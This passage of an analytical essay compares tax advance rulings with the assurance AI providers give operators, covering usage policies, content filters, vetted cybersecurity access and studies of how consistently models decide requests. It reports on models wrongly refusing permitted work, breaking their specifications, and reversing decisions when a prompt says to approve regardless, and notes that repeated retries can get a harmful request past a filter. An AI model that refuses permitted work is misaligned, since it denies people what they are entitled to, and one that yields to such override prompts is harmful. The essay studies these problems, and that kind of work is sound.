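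Givati thought most companies would avoid these agreements for the same reasons they avoid rulings, and he predicted that applications would not grow much even if the IRS worked faster. His argument is weaker here in one respect, because these agreements are secret, so a generous one cannot become a public example.

The calculation also changes because a multinational uses the same pricing method every year. Suppose the IRS has a 30% chance of examining the method in each of five years, and one examination lets it correct all five. The chance of at least one examination is then 83%, above the 77% threshold in the earlier example. Two countries may also tax the same profit, which an agreement between their authorities can prevent. The sums can be very large. In 2006 Glaxo settled its long pricing dispute with the IRS for $3.4 billion. Multinationals with large and obvious transactions between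 subsidiaries therefore have much more reason to apply than a company planning a single doubtful deduction.

### What companies say and what researchers have measured

Surveys give the clearest evidence that businesses dislike uncertainty about tax. Diller and colleagues cite a 2014 survey by the accounting firm EY of 830 tax and finance executives, in which 85% of companies with American headquarters reported more risk or uncertainty about tax rules than two years earlier. In a 2016 OECD survey for a joint report with the IMF on tax certainty, many businesses said that uncertainty affected their decisions, including investment.

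Such answers do not establish that a ruling would have changed a particular decision. Companies can tell a survey that certainty is valuable without paying for it, and they have an interest in persuading governments to provide it. Applying for a ruling costs money, and the American figures suggest that many companies are unwilling to pay. Disclosure may also discourage some companies. International Tax Review's *Authorities and taxpayers say ‘rulings have got a bad rep’* reports that tax directors were avoiding rulings because of wider disclosure rules and looking for certainty elsewhere.

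Even in theory, rulings may not increase investment. Suppose a hundred projects would each be worth $3 million if the tax authority accepted their treatment, and another hundred would each be worth $6 million. An objection would cost a project $10 million, the chance of an objection is 40%, and the authority audits everyone. Without rulings, companies would drop the smaller projects, because the expected loss of $4 million exceeds their value, and carry out all the larger ones. With free rulings, they would carry out only the sixty of each kind whose treatment the authority accepted. The country would gain sixty smaller projects worth $180 million in total and lose forty larger ones worth $240 million.

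The companies are still better off, because they avoid projects that would have lost them money. But a government that offered rulings to increase investment would have reduced it. Diller and colleagues find this effect in their basic model, in which a revenue-maximising authority would set the fee so high that no investor gained from applying. If small projects are much more common than large ones, or if applications save the authority enough in audit costs, it does better to charge a fee that some investors will accept. Chen, Hieber and Sureth-Sloane (2025), in *How Much to Pay for Tax Certainty?*, extend the analysis to projects with uncertain earnings and to different rules on offsetting losses. Both analyses are theoretical, so they can show how rulings might affect investment but not how much they have affected it.

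The effect on disputes is equally uncertain. Suppose a hundred companies have the doubtful deal from the earlier example. If none of them asks for a ruling, audits find twenty of the deals and the IRS objects to eight. If they all ask, forty receive an unfavourable ruling. The number of disputes falls only if fewer than eight of those forty companies end up in a dispute. That seems likely if companies can still redesign their deals, but less likely where they can challenge the ruling itself, as in Australia. Even then, an early dispute over agreed facts should be cheaper than one that starts years later.

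Researchers have measured little of this. The conference paper *Does Voluntary Private Tax Disclosure Reduce IRS Audit Risk* links letter rulings that companies mention in their published accounts and other filings to later signs of an IRS audit. It describes research on the consequences of voluntary tax disclosure as just beginning. Its comparison has the same selection problem as the studies of cooperative programmes, because companies choose whether to apply for rulings. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of rulings or pricing agreements on investment or the number of disputes.

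### The British cost estimate

Before the Advance Tax Certainty Service opened, HMRC estimated that it would need £4.1 million for staff and possibly £1.6 million for IT over a forecast period ending in 2030–31. If the service handled a hundred applications in that time, each would cost £57,000, which is small compared with a project worth hundreds of millions of pounds. The threshold was later cut, which will probably raise the total cost.

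HMRC also expected the service to have no effect on tax revenue and no significant effect on the wider economy. The service could still help individual projects, since even a large power station is small compared with the British economy. But the official estimate does not support the claim that clearances will noticeably increase national investment.

HMRC plans to consider monitoring the service through information from its own staff and feedback from businesses. This would show whether applicants were satisfied, but satisfied applicants might have invested anyway. A better test would be to compare projects made eligible by the lower threshold, costing between £300 million and £1 billion, with slightly smaller ones that are still excluded. HMRC could follow both groups for several years to see how many projects go ahead and how many end in a tax dispute. There may be too few projects for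 a precise answer, and some companies might enlarge their plans to qualify. For this comparison, HMRC would need to start collecting data on the smaller projects now, since their owners have no reason to contact the service.

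## Advance assurance for businesses that build on AI models

Businesses that build products on AI models also spend money before they know how someone else will apply an open-ended rule to them. An AI provider, such as OpenAI (GPT) or Anthropic (Claude), trains a model and offers access to it. An operator is an organisation that builds a product on a provider's model and gives the model standing instructions for it. Providers approve some operators in advance, mostly for cybersecurity and biology, but they promise much less than a tax authority does in a ruling.

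### A charity whose assistant must discuss doses

Suppose a small harm reduction charity helps people who use illegal drugs. It knows that some clients will take drugs whatever anyone tells them, and wants fewer to overdose or take dangerous combinations. The charity spends £60,000 on an AI assistant for its website and instructs the model to answer questions about doses frankly and without lecturing.

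The provider's usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do, might not allow this. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review any recommendation about an individual's medication, including the dose, before that individual receives it. This requirement appears in a version dated to 12 November 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. General information about how a treatment works needs no review, so explaining how long a drug's effects last is probably acceptable. But if a client gives his weight, lists his other medicines and asks whether to take more, the answer applies to him personally and probably needs review.

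The policy does not mention harm reduction or make clear whether an illegal drug counts as medication, but it does cover interpreting someone's symptoms to decide how urgently they need help. The charity could employ a nurse to check these answers, but a client who feels ill at two in the morning may not be able to wait for her.

Automatic filters could also stop the assistant. These are separate programs that check the messages going into and out of a model. A filter might block a question because it contains a drug name and a quantity, even if the policy allows the charity to answer it. Anthropic accepts that a block does not by itself mean the customer has broken the policy.

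Finally, the model could apply a purpose-based override, which means refusing or departing from an instruction that no specific rule forbids, because it judges that following the instruction would serve a harmful end. For example, it might conclude that a client who asks about a large dose is planning suicide. The charity would want the model to refuse some requests, such as a client asking how much of a sedative to put in a friend's drink, but it also wants to know that the model will not treat ordinary clients with the same suspicion.

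An assurance about one of these restrictions does not settle the others. Even if the provider confirmed that its policy allows the product, a filter could still block half the questions. If the provider then relaxed the filter, the model could still decline to answer. The charity would be in much the same position as a developer who has clearance that an asset qualifies for a deduction but can still lose the deduction under a purpose test. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which describes its scheme for security professionals, warns approved users that the model may still refuse work the scheme allows and that filters may still block it.

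### OpenAI's review of products before launch

OpenAI used to require a "production review" before any application built on its models could go live. It set this requirement in 2020, when it opened its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model. It argued that it could not easily predict how people would use its models, so it was safer to start with approved customers and uses and widen access over time. In November 2021, OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers who wanted to experiment with GPT-3, its main model at the time, but continued to review applications before launch (OpenAI, 2021).

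Later, OpenAI asked developers to register an application with a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of less than two minutes. They no longer had to wait for a reply, as long as the application followed the policies and sent OpenAI an identifier for each user. According to the list of changes in OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), the wait ended on 25 October 2022 and registration ended on 9 November. In a forum post, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a developer quoted OpenAI's explanation that it expected a combination of automated and manual monitoring to prevent misuse more effectively, with less "up-front friction" for developers.

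OpenAI's reasoning about misuse was sound. A reviewer who watches a two-minute recording sees only what the developer chose to show, while monitoring covers what people do with the product. But operators lost the chance to hear about a problem before their customers did. Like British taxpayers under self-assessment, they must now apply the rules to their own plans and find out later whether the authority agrees. Even the old review came fairly late, since the charity would have had to build enough of its assistant to record it.

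OpenAI still uses prior approval in some cases. Its *We're updating our Usage Policies* lists approval requirements, effective from 20 November 2026, for national security and law enforcement uses and for intermediaries that provide access to its models. These requirements protect OpenAI and the public more than the applicant. Operators in other fields have no comparable procedure for finding out whether a planned use is allowed.

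### Changing a cloud platform's filters

Many operators get their models through a cloud company. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its Azure platform, has relaxed its registration rules too. In 2024, its page *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* restricted customers to the uses they had selected on a registration form and left access to Microsoft's sole discretion. In 2026, most customers can use the models without registering, and all customers can choose how severe content has to be before a filter acts.

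Customers still need approval to turn a filter partly or fully off, and only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. When a customer asked about the progress of an application in June 2025, a Microsoft moderator explained this rule and suggested contacting the sales team to become a managed customer (*Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application*, 2025). In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, another customer, nonplasmic (2025), complained of constant problems with overly strict filters and asked for help after Microsoft turned down a request to remove them. The complaint suggests that this customer did not know what to do next, though an anonymous complaint does not establish that the filters were wrong.

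The charity might manage by adjusting the severity setting. If it needed a filter turned off, its small size would put it at a disadvantage before anyone had considered the assistant's purpose, whereas a large company with the same need could ask its account manager.

### Exceptions to the usage policy

The firmest assurance is a contract that changes the usage policy. Anthropic offers this only to selected government customers, according to its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026). It may, for example, allow an agency to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic decides by considering the agency's legal powers, the safeguards against misuse, the degree of democratic oversight and whether the agency is willing to keep discussing its use with Anthropic. At the time, the exceptions covered only models in a lower category of risk. An agency with such a contract can point to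 agreed terms if Anthropic later objects to its use.

Charities cannot get these exceptions. In its policies, OpenAI has invited anyone who believes it should permit a prohibited use to let it know, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Usage Policies*. Such feedback might persuade OpenAI to change a rule, but an operator could not rely on that when planning a launch.

### Vetted access for cybersecurity and biology

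Filters designed to stop attackers also interrupt the work of security professionals, who often test a system by trying to break into it. Both providers now let vetted users work with fewer restrictions.

Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and is open to individuals and organisations. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff carry out authorised attacks. Specialized Access is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Applicants prove who they are and describe their work. Firms seeking Red Team Access also supply evidence such as a professional accreditation. Small firms without an accreditation may have to show a redacted test report or a client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and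 Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand was delaying Red Team decisions.

One recipient posted an approval email from an earlier version of the scheme, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The approval covers one account and only the uses described in the application. Anthropic monitors the account and may revoke or narrow the approval if the activity falls outside those uses. Some uses, including ransomware development, stay blocked. An approved user who thinks a filter has blocked something by mistake can submit the details on a form, and Anthropic's staff will review that block.

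OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. OpenAI may ask for information about an applicant's organisation, its security skills and the work it plans to do. After approval, the model refuses less often but still refuses some requests, and buying a contract does not secure access. OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of the application page, sets out the terms for organisations. A customer promises that its information is correct "in all respects" and must report material changes. Giving false information or failing to report such a change is a material breach of the contract. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund if it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business.

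These obligations resemble a taxpayer's duty to disclose facts, but OpenAI's customer gets much less in return. HMRC accepts a declaration made to the best of the applicant's knowledge and is then bound for up to five years. OpenAI's customer guarantees its facts outright and must compensate OpenAI for third-party claims if someone misuses the customer's credentials, yet OpenAI can end access at any time. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to how anyone uses the model. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that from September 2026, individual members without a physical security key return to standard access.

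| Arrangement | Who can apply | What the applicant discloses | What approval gives | Whether the provider can withdraw it | Whether it explains refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified filters on Azure | Customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme | Information requested on a form | Filters partly or fully off | Microsoft promises no fixed term | No promise of reasons |
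| Policy exceptions | Selected government bodies | Proposed use, legal powers and safeguards | Contract terms that replace parts of Anthropic's policy | Depends on the contract | General criteria published |
| Cyber Verification Program | Individuals for the lowest level; organisations for all | Identity, work, security controls and, for higher levels, evidence of expertise | Fewer blocks on described security work | Yes, if Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies | General reasons published; a form for disputed blocks |
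| Daybreak | Individuals for the lower level; organisations for both | Identity, security skills and planned work | Fewer refusals on specified models | Yes, at OpenAI's discretion | No promise of reasons; customers can report unexpected blocks |

In an earlier version of its programme page, Anthropic listed factors that may lead it to refuse an organisation, including the nature of the organisation's work, its legal environment and its customers. A rejected applicant can compare itself with the list and try again after seven days, but Anthropic does not undertake to say which factor decided the case.

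Access to biology capabilities has so far been more selective. OpenAI has given some American and allied government partners in public health and biodefence wider access to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model. Anthropic has developed a programme with the US government for the advanced biology capabilities of one of its Claude models, which it expected to open to scientists. It also offered grants for research on rare diseases and told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology filters might be eligible for exemptions. An exemption agreed along with the funding is useful to a scientist because it comes before the work starts.

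None of these schemes helps the charity, and even a security company would struggle to get approval for a similar product. Daybreak approval covers only internal work, and products that serve customers need to go through a separate partner programme. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which staff use Claude on a client's behalf, and for some products whose users cannot direct the model. It does not yet accept them for products in which customers write their own prompts, as the charity's clients would. A provider that has checked its customer's identity still has no information about the people who will type the questions.

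### Examples in the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

The policies and schemes described so far contain little about how a model should judge a particular request. Both companies cover that in separate documents. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, sets out how its models should behave and includes many sample requests with good and bad replies. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, devotes more space to the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude.

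In a pair of examples in the first Model Spec, the model refuses to give a user tips on getting away with shoplifting small items, but lists popular shoplifting methods for a user who claims to own a shop and asks what to look out for. OpenAI acknowledged that the second user might be lying, but preferred to treat the user as truthful because the model would otherwise be useless to real shop owners. It considered a user who lied to be responsible for the misuse.

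Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to follow an operator's unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. An airline might tell its assistant not to discuss the weather, for example, so that customers don't take a remark about it as a prediction of delays. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Under the constitution, Claude might also be more forthcoming about the maximum dose of a medicine if there is good evidence that the person asking is a doctor, while bearing in mind that people sometimes pretend to be one.

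The charity can learn from both documents. It should explain in its instructions who its clients are and why they need frank answers, as the shop owner explained why he was asking. But its clients are not doctors, and a wrong answer could do much more harm than the theft of a coat. The charity has to judge which differences matter, as with HMRC's worked examples.

The charity also has nobody to enforce the answer. British courts must take HMRC's approved examples into account, but neither company has made its examples a term of the operator's contract. The documents describe the behaviour the companies are aiming for, and both companies acknowledge that their models do not always achieve it. If the model refuses a request that closely matches an example, the charity can report a mistake, but it has no right to have the product work as described.

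### Why some operators need assurance

The charity will have spent most of its £60,000 before the first client asks a question. Anthropic reserves the right to respond with anything from a warning to ending access if it then decides that the product breaks its policy. Testing would not reveal this risk, because the model may answer every test question without the filters blocking any, and someone at Anthropic may still object later. An answer about whether the product complies with the policy would therefore be more useful to the charity than a promise about individual refusals.

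Operators also have little way of knowing why a request failed. The same question might fail because a filter detected a drug's name, or because the model classed the client's motives as suspicious. The charity could respond to the second problem by explaining its work better, but this would not change the filter. A company that spends millions of pounds a year with a provider can ask its account manager to look into the problem, while a small charity may only be able to submit a form.

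Filters have become more accurate on average. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a new set of filters against weapons-related requests had raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and a year later it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for their successor. Anthropic also claims that the cybersecurity filters it introduced with its Fable 5.1 model in September 2026 block 60% fewer harmless requests than before. It attributes part of this improvement to a rule change that lets users look for software vulnerabilities with that model. These are the company's own measurements, and the percentage reduction does not show how often legitimate users still get blocked.

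An average can also hide a serious problem for a few operators. At a rate of 0.05%, filters would block 50 of every 100,000 conversations. If all 50 were legitimate and came from specialists who accounted for 1,000 of those conversations, the filters would block 5% of the specialists' conversations. The charity could face a similar problem with a filter sensitive to drugs, because almost every question it receives is about drugs.

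Vetting can solve such problems quickly. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher one morning and the company approved the researcher within three hours. The newsletter describes the original block as correct because the system could not yet identify the user. It also suggests that public, demonstrable work may have helped early applicants, which would favour established researchers over newcomers.

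### Why most operators may not

For most products, testing is a substitute for assurance that takes little effort. The charity could write 2,000 realistic questions, run them through the assistant and have someone read the answers, which would take about 33 hours at a minute each. If the assistant wrongly refused none of them, the charity could be about 95% confident that the true rate for similar questions was below 0.15%. With 200 questions a day, it should expect no more than about one wrongful refusal every three days. The result would apply only to the version tested, and a model can give different answers to the same question.

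A taxpayer cannot test a transaction in this way and has more to lose from a single adverse decision. If a coding assistant declines a request, a programmer may lose ten minutes. Even the charity could limit the harm by having its website display a telephone number and a page written by its staff whenever the model refused. A company cannot choose a different tax authority for its British profits, whereas an operator can switch providers, although switching costs money and the next provider may have similar rules.

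Advance review would be manageable if it were limited to organisations whose products deal with sensitive subjects. If 500 of them each needed five hours, two people could do the work in a year. Reviewing every product would take far more staff. OpenAI had tens of thousands of developers in 2021, and spending two hours on each of 50,000 products would take 100,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 60 people. Many operators would also have changed their instructions before the reviewers finished.

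Even with an assurance that the model will answer, the answer may be wrong. *HRIPBench* (2025), a test of language models on questions from people who use drugs, found that leading models of the time struggled to give accurate information and sometimes gave dangerous answers. Newer models may do better, but a provider that had promised frank answers about doses could be blamed for a death. The provider would probably want the charity to check the answers against medical sources first, which would add to the cost of the review.

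The hardest objection to answer is that applicants can lie. Someone who wanted advice on drugging other people could describe a charity as convincingly as a real charity could, and approval would then help the wrong person. Anthropic reduces this risk in its cyber programme by preferring evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A British charity could offer similar evidence, because its regulator publishes its accounts and trustees' names. These records would show that the charity exists and probably that it does the work it describes, but not why a particular client was asking about a dose. The provider would therefore still have reason to let the model refuse some questions after approving the charity.

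## Whether a model's judgements are consistent enough to be ruled on in advance

Before promising an operator that its model would accept a certain kind of request, a provider would need to know how consistently the model decides such requests. The decision can vary with random sampling, the wording of the request, the earlier conversation, or an update to the model. Sampling settings can reduce the randomness, and keeping to one version avoids updates, but an operator has little control over how its customers phrase a request or what they said before it.

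### Four sources of variation

A language model writes its reply in pieces, each about a word long. It calculates how probable each possible next piece is and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable piece, so in theory the same request always gets the same reply.

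In practice some randomness remains. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 hard legal questions to three models, 20 times each, at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named each party as the rightful winner at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Possible causes are that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that a cloud service may send identical requests to different machines. Those models are now old, but the problem persists. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model divided 50 court judgments into legal issues twice under identical settings, and the two runs matched completely on only 30 of the judgments.

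A model's verdict can also change with the wording of a request. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared how often each of 25 models gave the same verdict when a request was reworded with how often it did so when the wording was identical. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and the loss was about three times as large on the task with graded answers as on any other. An operator cannot avoid this by keeping to close paraphrases, because *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that closeness in meaning did not predict whether the verdict would stay the same.

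A lower temperature can hide the effect of wording. Suppose a model refuses one version of a question 30% of the time and a paraphrase 60% of the time. If it made the more likely decision every time, it would always answer the first and refuse the paraphrase. Repeated tests of either version would look perfectly consistent, even though the outcome depended entirely on the phrasing. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) similarly finds that a model can become more consistent between repeated calls while becoming more sensitive to wording.

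Models are much more consistent when the decision follows a clear rule. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models cases such as a mortgage application with a credit score of 672, where the rules required 680. Some versions added a moving story of hardship, and others added a neutral passage of similar length. The story made almost no difference to the models' decisions, whereas separate studies have found that emotional framing substantially affects people. A purpose test has no such threshold, so this result is weak evidence of how a model would judge somebody's motives.

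The conversation history can affect a model's judgements because the model rereads the earlier messages each time it replies. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Told that a deadly virus was spreading outside, it locked a couple in the lift for their safety. When later told that some time had passed, it applied the same laws but let them out. Whoever deploys the model can avoid this effect by starting a new conversation for each question, but the model then loses any earlier explanation of why the user is asking. Some of this variation is desirable, since a model should treat a question about poisons differently after a threat.

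Updates are the easiest source of inconsistency to control. Many providers let an operator request a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the provider retires it. In *BMMS* (2026), Rhodes and Singer tested two OpenAI models against the firm obligations in OpenAI's own Model Spec. On the same set of requests, GPT-4o broke them 41.5% of the time and the newer GPT-5.5 31.7%. An update that lowers the average violation rate can still make the model refuse something an operator relied on. Keeping the old version also doesn't stop the provider from changing its separate filters.

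### What a small error rate does to a long task

If a model wrongly refuses 1% of permitted requests, an operator that sends it 10,000 permitted requests should expect about 100 wrongful refusals. The effect is larger when a model works through a long task by itself. If a task has 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At an error rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 10%, and at 0.01% it is about 1%.

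Independence here means that the result of one step does not help predict the next. Treating steps as independent is a simplification, because steps in the same task share a subject and a conversation. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, the number that starts the random choices. Even at temperature zero, between 4.9% and 12.0% of the prompts got different decisions, depending on the model. The unstable prompts were concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen classed 89% of the copyright prompts as unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm. The models should have refused most of these prompts, so the figures do not measure wrongful refusals, but inconsistent decisions on permitted requests probably cluster by subject too.

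An average error rate can be almost useless to an operator because it doesn't show how the errors are clustered. Suppose each task has 100 steps. If the model refuses every step in 1% of tasks and none in the rest, its average error rate is 1% and 1% of tasks fail. The average is also 1% if every task contains exactly one step that the model always refuses, but then every task fails.

It also matters whether a retry would correct a mistaken refusal. If such errors occurred independently 1% of the time, one retry would cut the rate to 0.01%, but a retry doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test of contract review, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same label in all twelve responses on 25 of 30 points, but four of those 25 labels were wrong. Retries can also help people who make harmful requests. A request with a 1% chance of getting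 through has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, so a provider has good reason to limit retries.

### How models apply rules that conflict or leave room for interpretation

Purpose-based overrides tend to arise where a model's instructions conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user who is due to address a board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve costs.

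Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios. Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. At least one of the five broke or may have broken it in 23.9% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 82.1% of scenarios where the five had disagreed strongly. One cause was a conflict within the Model Spec, which required models to assume good intentions but also to avoid giving dangerous help. Both instructions could apply to a request with a plausible research use.

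The three models that graded the answers disagreed too. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1% of 5,000 responses, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found one in about 36%. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The o3 model accepted the reply because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet graded it inaccurate because it left out established science. Two tax advisers could disagree in a similar way about whether an omission is a misstatement. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard scenarios, so these percentages do not describe ordinary requests, but hard requests are the ones an operator would mainly want assurance about.

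He and colleagues studied how much of the disagreement comes from how the rules are drafted. They adapted 56 rules from an early version of Anthropic's constitution and asked five open models whether replies in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models agreed more when told how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or broadly. These instructions resemble the conventions judges follow when reading statutes.

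Redrafting the rules helped more. He and colleagues had one model apply each rule under twelve different methods of interpretation and measured the disagreement by its entropy. If a reply complies under a share *p* of the twelve readings, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is zero when all twelve agree, 0.41 when one differs and 1 when they split evenly. Average entropy was 0.265 for a rule requiring the model's reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, but 0.027 for a version saying that the reply must not "promote or condone" them. This is probably because readers can argue about whether a soup recipe opposes torture, but it plainly does not condone it.

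The new version is also less demanding, since a reply can now comply by saying nothing about the subject. He and colleagues accept that a rule can become more consistent without matching what its author intended. A provider that rewrote its rules to make refusals more predictable would face the same choice as a legislature deciding between a rule and a standard.

### Whether people are more consistent

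People also disagree when the rules don't settle the answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among a panel of three leading models.

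The whole difference between the examiners and the panel came from one question. On the other ten answers, both scored 0.75. For that question, the grading rules did not say how to score an answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. None of the 26 models took the stricter view.

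A tax authority might not welcome uniform judgements from models. Britain's double reasonableness test protects reasonable minority views of an arrangement, and a panel of models that always settled on the majority view could miss them. Models that agree may also be wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three models agreed with each other about how comprehensive a legal analysis was much more than three human annotators did, but each model's scores matched the annotators' average only weakly.

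Other comparisons suggest that people do little better than models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took all their questions from American appeals that had split the judges two to one. A legal expert who read contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in them, only a different weighing of the arguments. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared models with physicians and psychologists deciding on disability benefits, and found that both groups' decisions fitted poorly with their own assessments of how well the person functioned. None of these studies tested tax officials, but there is no obvious reason why officials would agree more often about purpose.

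### Prediction and commitment

Taxpayers can rely on rulings even though officials disagree, because a ruling limits what the authority may do rather than predicting what an inspector will think. Suppose HMRC clears a deduction that 40 out of 100 inspectors would have refused. If one of those 40 later examines the return, the company is as safe as if all 100 had agreed, provided it described the facts properly.

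A provider that reports wrongful refusals in 1% of tests is giving the operator a prediction, as HMRC does when it says it considers a company's loan low-risk. If the rate turns out to be 5%, the operator has no claim unless the contract gives it one. If an inspector ignores a clearance, HMRC can correct the mistake before the company has to pay, but when a model refuses a customer, the refusal takes effect at once, before anyone can check it against the provider's promise.

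A provider can still promise to allow a request. It can change the system to make a refusal less likely or impossible, or it can accept the consequences when the model refuses.

### Designs for a binding assurance

Under a verified permission, the provider would check an operator's identity and planned use, attach a permission to the operator's requests, and train the model to treat the listed uses as approved. The model would then have to decide whether a request falls within the list, which is closer to checking a credit score than to judging a motive. The permission would have to reach the model through a channel that users cannot write to, because a permission that users could type would be easy to forge. Chun and Elkins found that seven of their eight models reversed a decision when the prompt told them to approve the application regardless. Even with a secure channel, training would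 make the model more likely to honour the permission but would not guarantee it.

A provider can make a firmer promise by adjusting its filters. If it switches off a filter for one account, that filter cannot block any of the account's requests, even those it would have misclassified. This can prevent some refusals. Zhang and colleagues, for example, traced Claude 4 Opus's refusal to draw up a study plan for synthetic biology to a separate filter against biological weapons. But the model itself can still refuse, as it can under the existing schemes for vetted users.

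A provider could also keep a tested version available for a fixed period and state its error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 independent test requests with no wrongful refusals, and about 30,000 for a rate below 0.01%. Three thousand rewordings of ten questions would not be enough, because they would mostly test the same ten decisions. The tests should also include adversarial requests. When Rhodes and Singer switched from direct to adversarial requests, GPT-4o's compliance score fell by 0.213 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scores of two Claude models barely changed.

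The parties would have to agree on who grades the tests. Rhodes and Singer, who work for an AI company, had three models grade the same stored responses. One tested model's score varied by as much as 0.216 between graders, but the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. A contract could therefore require a new version to do no worse than the old one on the same requests with the same grader. This would be easier to verify than an absolute rate, and it would protect an operator against a bad update, but it would not guarantee the answer to any particular request.

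The remaining design compensates the operator when the assurance fails. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs an operator £4 in staff time, and the provider has promised a rate of no more than 0.1%. If the true rate is 1%, 10,000 requests produce 100 wrongful refusals, 90 more than promised, and the provider owes £360. Checking whether all 100 were really wrongful would take more than eight hours at five minutes each, which could easily cost as much as the compensation. The parties could instead check a random sample and apply the result to the rest.

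Money is not always the right remedy, since it would not help a charity's client who needed an answer about a dose at two in the morning. For that kind of product, the provider could promise to have staff review refusals quickly, or to let the operator go back to an earlier version.

### Harm outside the approved use

Suppose a security firm has permission to use a model to test a retailer's network by attacking it. Halfway through, the model finds that some of the addresses on its list belong to a hospital. The permission does not cover the hospital, just as an advance ruling does not cover a different transaction, so the model can stop without breaking the provider's promise.

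The decision is harder if the target stays the same but the person's purpose changes. Suppose the tester writes that the retailer dismissed him yesterday and that he wants to delete its backups before anyone notices. If the model still had to honour the permission, it would help him do serious damage, but if it could set the permission aside whenever a request seemed suspicious, the firm would have little more assurance than before applying for it.

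| Design | What the provider commits to | What it leaves to the model when the conversation shows harm |
|---|---|---|
| Verified permission | Training the model to accept listed uses | Whether the request is still within the permission |
| Adjusted filters | Not blocking listed content automatically | The whole decision, though other filters may still act |
| Tested version | Keeping the version available and stating its error rate | The whole decision; a justified refusal does not count as an error |
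| Remedy | Paying for wrongful refusals or reviewing them | The whole decision; the provider owes nothing if the refusal was justified |

A provider could reduce the model's discretion by listing facts that end the permission, much as a GAAR clearance could lapse if certain stated facts proved false. For the security firm, these might be a target outside the agreed network, a statement that the client has withdrawn its consent, or a request to destroy data. The model would still have to recognise these facts, but would not have to infer the tester's motives from his tone. A list cannot cover every danger, so the provider would probably also let the model pause in other serious cases and refer them to someone who can telephone the firm.

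A tax authority can usually correct its mistakes more easily than a model provider can. If an applicant lied about its purpose, HMRC can revoke the clearance and collect the tax later, but a provider cannot restore backups that its model has helped someone delete. The provider therefore has good reason not to promise that the model will never refuse. It could more safely promise to compensate the operator for wrongful refusals, which would bind the provider and still let the model stop when it finds evidence of harm.
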